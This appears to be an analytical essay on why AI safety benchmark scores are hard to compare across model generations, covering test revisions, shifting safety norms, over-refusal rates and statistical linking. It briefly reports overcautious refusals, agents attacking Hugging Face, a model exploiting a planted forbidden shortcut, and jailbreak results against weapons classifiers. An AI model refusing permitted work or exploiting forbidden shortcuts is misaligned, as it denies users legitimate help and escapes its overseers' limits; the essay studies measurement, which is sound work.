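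Anthropic changed the long-conversation tests more openly. It substantially revised the one on tracking and surveillance in June and added one on elections in July. In September it replaced its influence operations test with a new one, with 16 scenarios and 10 conversations for each. Partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful, so scores on the old and new tests would not be directly comparable even if the scenarios were the same. Anthropic had also retired a set of harder single-request tests in May, a few releases after introducing them, because recent models scored at or near the maximum.

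### Re-running the old models

Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as having a "substantially improved safety profile" compared with previous Claude models. To support a claim like that after a test has changed, the developer should run the older models on the new version of the test. Rescoring their saved responses is enough only if nothing but the judge has changed.

In September, Anthropic revised a test of its safeguards against cyber attacks. An automated attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, see which attempts the safeguards blocked, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, upgraded one of the graders and settled on eight runs per model. It then re-ran Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.1. Because all four models took the revised test, their scores can be compared without working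 out how much each change affected them. It also helps to try out a new test before relying on it. Anthropic ran the elections test internally over a couple of launches before reporting any results.

Comparing models within a card can also show how much of a trend is real. When each model's score comes from its own card, the harmless response rate without a system prompt falls 3.3 points in just over three months, from 97.98% for Opus 4.8 to 96.34% for Opus 5 and 94.67% for Fable 5.1. Comparisons within cards account for 2.8 points of that drop, since Opus 5 scored 1.12 points below Opus 4.8 in the July card and Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 in the September card. The change in the test therefore explains only a small part of the drop. The newer models did worse on this test, but they also almost completely stopped refusing harmless requests (over-refusal fell from 0.35% to zero),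 and the claude.ai system prompt removed most of the problem.

Readers can't always tell which scores come from a new run. Opus 4.8's score and interval are the same to two decimal places in June and July, so Anthropic probably reused the earlier result. That is reasonable if the test hadn't changed, but the note about routine updates appears under the tables in both cards whether or not a particular score has changed. A test version and run date beside each score would tell readers much more.

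Re-running a test also requires access to the old model. When Anthropic revised the surveillance test in June, it had withdrawn Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to a US government export control directive, and it left both out of the new results. If an old model is unavailable, its results can only be compared with newer ones through models tested on both versions, using the statistical linking methods of educational testing.

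Publishing a test lets outsiders re-run it on any model that is still available. Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5, for example, describes an open-source test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. Developers can't publish every safety test, because publishing the prompts makes it easier for them to end up in later models' training data.

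Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit that tests for misbehaviour across many simulated situations. It calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on that audit. Adding harder situations would lower every model's score, so the scores are mainly useful for ranking models tested on the same version of the audit. A score from an earlier system card isn't a safe baseline for a newer model, even if the audit has the same name.

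OpenAI also includes earlier models in its tables, using their latest versions. This suits a customer choosing a model today, but it makes the history harder to follow, because a change to the test or an update to the model may have altered an old model's score.

On September 22, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests in the Astra card, which was less than three weeks old, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone collecting results from the card now has to choose between two versions of some tests. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had run with the wrong configuration, so scores copied on launch day are out of date.

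### Tests built from past failures

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they all score close to 100%. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi discusses an OpenAI test on which GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. Thezvi considers 99.8% far too high for a realistic test. The failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, but thezvi complains that OpenAI didn't describe exactly what the test measured. The rise could reflect a serious regression or a handful of unimportant cases. For a second opinion, thezvi looked at a score that Anthropic had published for GPT-5.4 Thinking in one of its own cards.

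OpenAI found that its Standard evaluations for disallowed content had become relatively saturated, and introduced harder tests called Production Benchmarks. These use conversations that resemble challenging examples from real use, and OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. Choosing cases this way can also distort comparisons between models.

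Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations. Its model responds badly half the time on 1,000 hard ones and 5% of the time on the other 9,000. In one run, the model gives about 500 bad responses to hard conversations and 450 to ordinary ones, and the developer builds a benchmark from those 950 conversations. When the same model is run on the benchmark, it responds badly to about 250 of the hard conversations and 22 or 23 of the ordinary ones, a failure rate of 29%. An identical successor would therefore seem to have fixed 71% of its predecessor's failures.

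Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People who join a medical trial because of one high blood pressure reading usually have a lower reading next time, even without treatment, because some were measured on a bad day. Likewise, some conversations get into the benchmark only because the model happened to respond badly once. Running the old model again, instead of counting its original failures, removes this part of the bias.

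Re-running tests doesn't help with the problem, already seen in Astra's jailbreak tests, that each model has its own weaknesses. Suppose two models each respond badly to 100 of the 10,000 conversations. Each model fails its same 100 on every run, and 50 of these are common to both. The models are equally safe, but on a benchmark made from the older model's 100 failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 50%. A benchmark made from the newer model's failures would reverse the scores. If the developer includes all 150 conversations that either model fails, both score 33%.

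OpenAI's tests could also favour a successor because of the conversations they use. OpenAI says its offline conversations are typically very long and contain undesired behaviour from past models in the earlier turns. An older model may be more likely to continue in a style it produced itself, and would then do worse than a newer model that didn't write those turns, though OpenAI reports no test of this.

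OpenAI also bases tests on past failures elsewhere in the Astra card. It measures factual errors using conversations in which users had flagged errors by its earlier models. One of the two measures is whether the new model repeats the flagged error, though even the model that made the error wouldn't repeat it every time. Another test is based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on hard hacking problems. OpenAI took similar problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

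That gap is too large to dismiss as regression to the mean, and OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target the test. The gap is good evidence that Astra avoids this failure, but much weaker evidence about how the two models compare on failures nobody has seen, because a new model may have weaknesses that a test based on an old incident won't find.

Developers have good reason to collect past failures, since they need to know whether they have fixed them. To compare generations, they could add a random sample of recent conversations or choose failures from every model they compare. Comparing two later models on an old benchmark is also fairer if neither supplied the failures, at least until the developer updates the benchmark with one model's failures.

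The bias makes a worse score more informative than a better one. If a test is built mostly from the failures of a model's predecessors, the new model starts with an advantage, so a worse score is a stronger sign of a real regression. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and OpenAI said it was working on improvements.

### When the benchmark and live users disagree

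OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different live users different models at the same time. These compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking. The two kinds of test sometimes gave opposite results.

| Change from predecessor | Production Benchmarks | Live users |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
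| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

The disagreement over Instant's handling of mental health could easily be chance, because both differences are small and bad responses are rare in live use. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Thinking's result on emotional reliance, because OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement among live users.

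Both results can be right, because the benchmark tests something close to the worst case, while live traffic is mostly ordinary conversations. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is extreme, and a new model responds badly to 35% of those, up from 30% for the previous model, but to 0.08% of ordinary ones, down from 0.10%. The new model scores worse on a benchmark of extreme conversations, but its overall rate of bad responses in live use falls from 0.13% to 0.115%.

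Using benchmark results for some releases and live results for others could determine whether emotional reliance appears to get better or worse in a pooled analysis. Live A/B tests have the advantage of exposing both models to the same mix of users. But that mix changes over time, so rates from tests a year apart still aren't directly comparable.

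## When the definition of safe behaviour changes

Most of the changes described so far affect how well a test detects unsafe behaviour. Developers also change what counts as unsafe, and a published score doesn't show which kind of change they made. For example, Anthropic's new judge in May 2026 improved how an existing norm was measured. That September, Anthropic changed the norm itself when it decided to count partial help as harmful.

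The norm has changed if a judge who applied both rules without mistakes would give some responses a different verdict under the new rule. Otherwise, only the measurement has changed. An old score from a poor judge is a bad estimate of a rate that still matters, and a tester may be able to correct it. A score from before a change of norm may be accurate, but it is the rate of a different behaviour. Statistical linking, which puts scores from two versions of a test on one scale, can't make these scores comparable because it works only when both versions measure the same thing.

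### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed what it counted as safe behaviour with GPT-5. It had trained earlier models to decide from the user's request whether to comply fully or refuse. In one example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information. This training worked well on openly malicious requests but badly on dual-use questions, because the information has both legitimate and harmful uses and the best response is often a partial answer.

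With the newer method, OpenAI trains the model to be as helpful as it can without breaking the safety policy. The model learns to answer harmless questions directly, to give general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and to decline everything else with a reason and some alternatives. During training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

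r = h × s

A seriously dangerous answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while safe general guidance with h = 0.6 would get 0.6. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative, so a refusal that includes an explanation can get a higher reward than a curt one.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, models were to refuse any request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or anything closely resembling one. The test is now whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, a model can answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of commonly known methods. But it should refuse if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, even when the information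 would otherwise be allowed.

In its controlled comparison of two variants of one model, OpenAI generated four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model grade them. The safe-completion variant was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, although OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably less severe. In the comparison of the two products, GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

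The helpfulness results need more care because graders used a scale of 1 to 4 that gives a hard refusal a 1 by definition. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion variant scored over a point higher than the refusal variant. But under the old norm, a hard refusal was a correct response to a malicious request, so part of this gain comes from scoring both models by a goal that only the safe-completion variant was trained to meet.

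OpenAI also averaged helpfulness over safe responses only, so two models' averages can cover different prompts. Suppose an older model answers seven of ten questions safely and fully, scoring 4 each time, and gives unsafe answers to the other three. Its average is 4. A newer model does equally well on the seven and gives safe, partial answers worth 3 to the rest, for an average of 3.7. It looks less helpful only because its answers to the three harder questions were safe and therefore counted. In other cases, the bias could favour the newer model.

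Human reviewers provided a useful check because OpenAI didn't show them its policy. Three to five people compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion variant's responses safe and 87% of the refusal variant's. They found the safe-completion variant's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal variant's in 30%. The change therefore looks like an improvement even by the reviewers' own idea of safety.

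### Why a refusal rate can't rank the two

Suppose a refusal-trained model gets 100 dual-use questions. It refuses 50 and answers 50 in full, and 20 of those answers are harmful. A model trained for safe completions refuses only 10 of the same questions and gives limited answers to the other 90, of which 8 are harmful. Counting every response other than a refusal as a failure, as the first version of the Gemma study did, would give the models failure rates of 50% and 90%. The second model would wrongly rank as less safe, even though it gives fewer than half as many harmful answers.

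Refusal rates are a poor guide to safety even among models with similar goals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe responses to harmful ones (r = -0.032). On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of harmful ones. The corresponding rates for a small Qwen model were 0.8% and 0.16%.

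OpenAI's main safety measure already scored the output rather than whether the model refused. The *o1 System Card* (2024) reports a score called not_unsafe, the share of responses that don't violate OpenAI's policy, and the cards for later models use the same name. But OpenAI revises that policy, so scores with the same name can reflect different rules. For example, a broad overview of car theft counts as safe under the new policy on illegal activity, but it would probably have counted against a model under the old one.

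The name of a training method can mislead in the same way. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for producing what it calls constructive safe completions, but the method aims to make refusals more useful without changing when the model refuses. OpenAI's method does change when the model refuses. A pooled estimate of "the effect of safe completions" that included both would combine interventions with different goals.

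### Published rules that moved

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that show some of these changes. On February 12, 2025, OpenAI announced a major update to its Model Spec. The company says in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the update reinforces users' freedom to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the Spec prohibits outright only sexual content involving minors, and allows erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. A test that counts all erotica as unsafe is therefore stricter than the Spec.

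Anthropic relaxed its rules on political content later that year. *Usage policy update* (2025), published on August 15, announced changes that took effect on September 15. According to Techedt's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, Anthropic had previously banned all content for political campaigns and lobbying. The new policy bans such content only if it is deceptive, disrupts democratic processes or targets voters. An ordinary lobbying letter was therefore against the rules in August but allowed in October, so the same refusal to write one went from correct to overcautious.

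The update loosened some rules, but Anthropic also expanded its rules on cybersecurity. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* adds that the requirements for high-risk uses, such as human oversight of legal and financial applications, now apply only to outputs that consumers see. A usage policy is mainly a set of rules for customers and doesn't dictate each response a model should give. It still affects safety scores because researchers base test prompts on such policies and keep using those prompts after the policy changes.

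Some changes are hard to classify, such as the emotional reliance test that OpenAI added in October 2025. If the old rules already implied that models shouldn't encourage unhealthy dependence, the test measured an existing norm for the first time. Otherwise, OpenAI added a new norm. Developers tend to describe their revisions as clarifications, so a tester has to compare verdicts on actual responses under the old and new rules to find out whether the norm changed.

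### How an unchanged model gets new scores

Suppose a test has 100 disallowed prompts and 100 allowed ones. Of the disallowed prompts, 80 are clear cases and 20 are borderline. The model answers 8 of the clear ones (10%) and 10 of the borderline ones (50%), so its unsafe rate is 18%. It refuses 2 of the allowed prompts, an over-refusal rate of 2%. The developer then decides that the borderline prompts are acceptable and moves them to the allowed set.

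| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed prompts | 100 | 80 |
| Answered | 18 | 8 |
| Unsafe rate | 18% | 10% |
| Allowed prompts | 100 | 120 |
| Refused | 2 | 12 |
| Over-refusal rate | 2% | 10% |

The unsafe rate has fallen by almost half and the over-refusal rate has risen fivefold, although the model's 200 responses are the same. A developer who published only the unsafe rate would appear to have made the model much safer.

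Cancer statistics have a similar problem, called stage migration. In 1985 Feinstein and colleagues compared lung cancer patients from 1977 with patients from 1953 to 1964. Survival was better in the later group at each stage of the disease, but better scans explained much of the difference. The scans found small spreads of cancer that doctors would previously have missed, so some patients who would have been classed as early-stage were now classed as late-stage. These patients tended to die sooner than the other early-stage patients but later than the other late-stage ones, so moving them raised average survival in both groups without anyone living longer.

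As with stage migration, reclassification moves the results for both groups in the same direction. The share of prompts that the model answers falls from 18% to 10% among the disallowed prompts and from 98% to 90% among the allowed ones. Stage migration makes both groups look better because longer survival is good at every stage. But answering is bad for a disallowed prompt and good for an allowed one, so reclassification improves the score on disallowed prompts and worsens the score on allowed ones.

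Researchers can also avoid stage migration by looking at all patients together, because overall survival doesn't depend on how doctors assign the stages. Adding up the model's mistakes doesn't work as well, because a developer who reclassifies a request has decided that a different response is right, whereas a scan finds cancer that was already there. The model makes 20 mistakes under either rule here only because it answered exactly half of the 20 borderline prompts. If it had answered 14 of them, the total would have fallen from 24 under the old rule to 16 under the new one.

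### A safeguard that changed its aim

The purpose of an intervention can change between generations too. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen conversations with Claude for help with weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", here meaning a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two systems. The first, a prototype built to resist attack, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The second was an improved version meant to be practical, and its constitution covered only chemical weapons.

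In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to use less computing power and raise fewer false alarms than the older design, while resisting attacks at least as well. They reimplemented the older design as a baseline and built three newer systems. The table leaves out the two intermediate systems. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

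| | 2025 prototype | 2025 improved version | 2026 baseline | 2026 production version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Resist attack | Be practical to deploy | Represent the older design | Cut cost and false alarms, stay robust |
| Forbidden content | CBRN | Chemical weapons | CBRN | CBRN |
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Outcome of attacks | No report by human attackers answered all 10 target questions | Over 95% of automated attempts refused | 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 human attack queries | 1 serious weakness in 198,000 human attack queries |
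| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost | – | 23.7% on top of the model's own cost | 100 (reference) | 3.5, relative to the baseline |

Only the last two columns use the same units throughout. The 2025 columns differ from each other in aim, forbidden content and method of attack, so a reader can't subtract one from the other or link either to 2026.

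The 2025 and 2026 refusal rates measure different things, although Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, an apparent fall of 87%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. The 2025 classifiers also targeted a narrower range of content. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with a CBRN list, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The fairest comparison is with the 2026 baseline, from which refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate systems refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

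The cost figures have different denominators. The 23.7% is a share of the protected model's cost, while the 3.5% is a share of the baseline classifiers' cost, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest a sevenfold saving. The production version is about 29 times cheaper than the baseline. The 40-fold saving in the paper's abstract is also correct, but it is relative to an intermediate system that cost 50% more than the baseline.

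Resistance to attack is the hardest result to compare, even within the 2026 paper. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Before testing the production version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave the attackers practice questions. The difference in results could also be luck. At the baseline's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The production version may well be more robust, but finding only one serious weakness is limited evidence of that, and the evidence for the cost savings is much stronger.

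### Scoring both generations under both norms

The best remedy is to keep every model's prompts and responses and score all the responses under both the old and new rules. In the 200-prompt example, suppose a new model trained to follow the new rule answers 6 of the 80 clear prompts and 18 of the 20 borderline ones, and refuses 2 of the original 100 allowed prompts.

| | Older model | Newer model |
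|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, old norm | 18% | 24% |
| Over-refusal rate, old norm | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe rate, new norm | 10% | 7.5% |
| Over-refusal rate, new norm | 10% | 3.3% |

If each model's card used the norm of its time, readers would see the unsafe rate fall from 18% to 7.5%. Eight of those 10.5 points come from the change of norm. When both models are scored under the new norm, the rate falls by 2.5 points. Under the old norm, the newer model is less safe than its predecessor.

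The tester needs the full responses because real changes of norm rarely just move prompts from one list to another. Under OpenAI's new policy, one question about car theft can have an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one, and a saved label such as "answered" doesn't show which the model gave. The tester also needs the old rules to score a new model by the old standard. Anthropic, for example, keeps its superseded *Usage Policy* (2024) online. The tester needs to check the judge separately under each norm, since it may apply one better than the other.

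Whichever norm they use, developers should report harm and over-refusal together, because changing the norm usually changes both. Al Hasan and Biswas label each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, so one set of labels gives both rates. Their two judges agreed well on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance, so human checking should focus on harm.

A low over-refusal rate doesn't guarantee useful answers either. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison of training methods in which the best one wrongly refused 9% of 200 acceptable prompts but gave a helpful and correct response to only 78.5%. The model answered the remaining 12.5%, but not helpfully and correctly. For models trained to give partial answers, most of the change could easily happen in this third group.

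Grading severity also helps, because it keeps information that a yes-or-no verdict loses. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people rate 1,250 prompts and the responses to them as safe, low, medium or high in severity. They rated 95 responses low, 39 medium and 7 high. The harm rate is therefore 11.3% if any harm counts, 3.7% if only medium and high severity count, and 0.6% if only high does. If a developer later decides to tolerate low-severity content, a tester can recalculate the old rate without rereading anything. This works only when the cutoff moves along the same scale. It doesn't help if the developer starts counting a new kind of harm, such as emotional dependence.

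Severity ratings would also make it easier to check claims like Google's in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer harmless requests than Gemini 2.0 and warned that this could affect its automated safety scores. Its staff reviewed the flagged responses and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". A false alarm is a mistake by the judge, but a violation that isn't egregious is still a violation unless Google has changed its norm. Publishing the number in each group would have shown how much of the loss was real.

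In OpenAI's severity ratings for 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But such ratings are expensive to collect because current models are poor substitutes for human raters. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 rate responses this way, it caught about half of the harms that people had labelled, and only 23% of the harms it flagged were real.

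### Which norm to judge by

Some people would judge each model by the norm of its time, because it seems unfair to mark o3 down for curt refusals when OpenAI had trained it to refuse. Judging models this way shows whether a developer met its own standard, which an auditor of a past release would want to know. It can't show that models are getting safer, because a developer could also reduce violations by relaxing its rules. Similarly, an average of intervention effects measured against those norms estimates how much the interventions reduced violations of the rules that applied at the time, which may not mean they reduced any particular harm.

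The alternative is to judge every model by today's norm, which shows which one behaves more as people now want. Newer models have an advantage here because their developers trained them to meet that norm, while older models were not trained to meet it. This isn't a bias for someone choosing a model to use, because the newer model does behave more as they want. But it doesn't show that the developer has become better at making models follow rules.

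Claims about progress across generations are better based on one norm applied to all the models. Today's norm is the natural choice for the main result, with results under the old norm reported beside it. If both norms give the same ranking, the change of norm doesn't matter much. If the rankings differ, as in the example above, more data won't settle which model is safer, because the difference depends on whether a model should answer the 20 borderline prompts. The developer has to defend its answer to that question directly.

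## Linking scores from an old test to a new one

If the norm hasn't changed and only the test has, a tester can sometimes compare scores from the old version with scores from the new one. It's better to run every model on the new version, but old models aren't always available. Educational testers have faced this problem for decades, because they can't give this year's exam to the students of ten years ago. They use statistical linking, which estimates the score on a new version that corresponds to a given score on the old one.

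### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to track achievement over time. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds and rose slightly among 13-year-olds. The 17-year-olds seemed to have lost about two years' worth of progress. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. NAEP had also changed how it gave the test, but the researchers couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

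The government appointed a panel of experts to investigate. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the panel found students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had to answer more background questions, which may have hurt the weaker students. The 1984 scores may also have been unusually high, because stiffer graduation requirements could have led more weak students to drop out before the test. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that a shift away from phonics, which teaches children to read by sounding out letters, could have caused part of it.

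Nobody could settle this with scores from different tests in different years. NAEP therefore ran a bridge study in 1988, giving students both the 1984 and the 1986 versions (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Students tested in the same year should read about equally well whichever version they take, so a consistent gap in scores between the versions must come from the tests.

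Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman's summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. A change in how schools taught reading was unlikely to reverse that quickly, which counts against Chall's explanation. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The report still described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP left the 1986 scores out of its published trends.

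The report's best-known advice, usually credited to Beaton, is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." This applies to more than the questions themselves, because the 1984 questions hadn't changed. Similarly, a harmful prompt can become easier or harder to refuse if the tester changes the system prompt or puts the harmful prompt later in a conversation. The report also advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments, so that they overlapped with the old ones.

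### Anchor models and common prompts

Linking scores from two versions of a test requires the versions to have models or prompts in common. Evaluators can run the same models, called anchor models, on both versions, or they can keep some of the old prompts in the new version and compare models on those.

Models are more convenient anchors than students because a student may be tired by the second test or remember something from the first, while a model can start every conversation fresh. But a developer may have only two or three old models still running, whereas a national assessment has thousands of students.

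Prompts common to both tests are more useful when the old model is no longer available but the tester has kept the model's result on each prompt. The tester must run those prompts on the new model with the same settings and judge. The new model must not have seen them in training.

Suppose a developer replaces version 1 of a safety test with a harder version 2. Two old models, A and B, are still available as anchors, so the developer runs both on each version. A third has been retired, and its successor has been tested only on version 2.

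| Unsafe responses | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 20% | 40% |
| Anchor B | 5% | 15% |
| Retired model | 10% | Unknown |
| Its successor | Not run | 20% |

The unsafe rate seems to have doubled between the retired model and its successor. To estimate what the retired model would have scored on version 2, the developer converts the anchors' rates to log-odds. A's log-odds go from -1.39 to -0.41, and B's from -2.94 to -1.73. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of 0.78:

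log-odds on version 2 = 0.78 + 0.85 × log-odds on version 1

The retired model's 10% is -2.20 in log-odds, which the formula converts to -1.10, or about 25% on the new test. The successor's 20% is therefore a five-point improvement rather than a regression.

The developer could also have drawn the line through the percentages themselves, which would give 23%. The choice makes little difference here because 10% lies between the two anchors' scores. It matters much more for a model that scored 1% on version 1, which would get about 4% on version 2 by the first method and 8% by the second. Neither figure is very reliable, because no anchor scored near 1%.

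Linking also adds sampling error, because the 25% is calculated from five measured rates. If each rate comes from a separate sample of 500 prompts, the 95% interval for the retired model's score on version 2 runs from about 19% to 32%. The successor's 20% is within that interval, so the developer couldn't rule out that the two models are equally safe. With 2,000 prompts per rate, an improvement of this size would be statistically significant, provided scores on the two versions are related by a straight line.

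Two anchor models can't show whether the same line fits other models, because a line can be drawn through any two points. Suppose the developer finds a third anchor that scored 10% on version 1. The line predicts 25% on version 2, but the model scores 18%. The models evidently don't all respond to the new version in the same way, and the successor's 20% might be a slight regression after all.

The single-request scores Anthropic published in May and June 2026 are a similar case. A line through the harmful response rates of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 predicts that Mythos Preview's rate would rise from 2.8% to 3.5%, but it rose to 4.1%. Anthropic had also changed how it calculated Mythos Preview's rate, which nobody could have discovered from the other two models' scores.

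### Modelling each prompt

A line between overall scores ignores which prompts each model failed. Item response theory, which NAEP has used since the 1980s, models each question separately. Applied to a safety test, the usual formula is

chance of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the trait being measured, the model's ability to respond safely. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model fails the prompt half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A model whose ability is two units above the prompt's difficulty fails it 12% of the time if a is 1, but only 2% if a is 2.

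The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the predictions the same. Two versions of a test with no prompts or models in common therefore produce two unrelated scales. If the versions share some prompts, and the tester assumes that those prompts have the same difficulty and discrimination in both, the tester can place all the other prompts and all the models on one scale, even if no model took both versions.

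The method needs results from many models. A test with 500 prompts has 500 difficulties and 500 discriminations to estimate, and ten models provide only ten results per prompt if each prompt is run once. Running each prompt many times gives a more precise estimate of how often those ten models fail it, but doesn't show how well the prompt would separate other models. A tester with few models would probably do better to assume that all prompts discriminate equally well and estimate only their difficulties.

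### When the same score means different things

Linking assumes measurement invariance, which means the relationship between the trait and the test results is the same for every group being compared. Here, an old model and a new one with the same θ should have the same chance of failing each prompt. If they don't, the prompts measure something different in each generation.

Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used from 1978 to 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news more, not because students had become better at science. Safety prompts can become easier in the same way if they leak into training data, or if a developer trains its new models against a particular kind of attack.

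Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, and each would normally fail 20% of the common prompts and 30% of the fresh ones. The new model fails only 16% of the common prompts because it learned safe answers to a fifth of them from its training data. A tester who takes this for a real improvement would estimate that the old model would have failed 36% of the fresh prompts, when the true figure is 30%, and would wrongly conclude that the new model is safer.

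A tester can look for this problem by comparing the models prompt by prompt. If a few common prompts have become much easier relative to the rest, the tester can drop them and recalculate the link. This doesn't help if the developer trained the new model on all the common prompts, because they would all have become easier together, as they would if the model had really improved.

A link can also go out of date. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) cites earlier research on 26 US states, which found that scores on the states' own tests rose by 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores between 2003 and 2005. A conversion between state and NAEP scores that was correct in 2003 would have been off by that much in 2005. The same could happen if a developer tunes its models against its own safety test but not an outside one.

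The formula also assumes that a single trait explains all the results. After the 1986 anomaly, NAEP split into a main test, which can follow changes in the curriculum, and a long-term trend test, which stays almost the same. Based on Kolen's figures for 1996, adjusted for the different scales, the median gap in science between boys and girls was more than twice as large among 13-year-olds on the trend test as among eighth-graders on the main test. No single conversion between the tests would therefore be right for both boys and girls. Kolen suggests that the trend test's heavier use of multiple-choice questions may be partly responsible for the difference.

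Safety tests cover many kinds of harm, so this problem is likely to be worse for them. Suppose both anchors are weak on questions about illegal drugs, while the retired model was weak on hacking. If version 2 has more drug questions, the anchors' scores will get much worse, and a link based on them will make the retired model look less safe than it was. Linking each category separately would avoid this but leave fewer prompts for each link.

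Scores near 0% or 100% cause a different problem because a single failure can change the log-odds a lot. In 500 trials, one extra failure raises a model's log-odds of failure by about 0.01 if it already had 100 failures, but by 0.7 if it had only one. The log-odds are undefined at 0%. A link between two tests that recent models almost never fail would therefore depend mostly on a few chance failures.

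### METR's new tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced many of these problems when it revised its main capability test. The test measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also updated 53 tasks and switched to different software for running the tests.

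METR re-ran old models on the new version, which shows how much the revision changed their scores. These are seven of those models.

| 50% time horizon, in minutes | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | -35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | -57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
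| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
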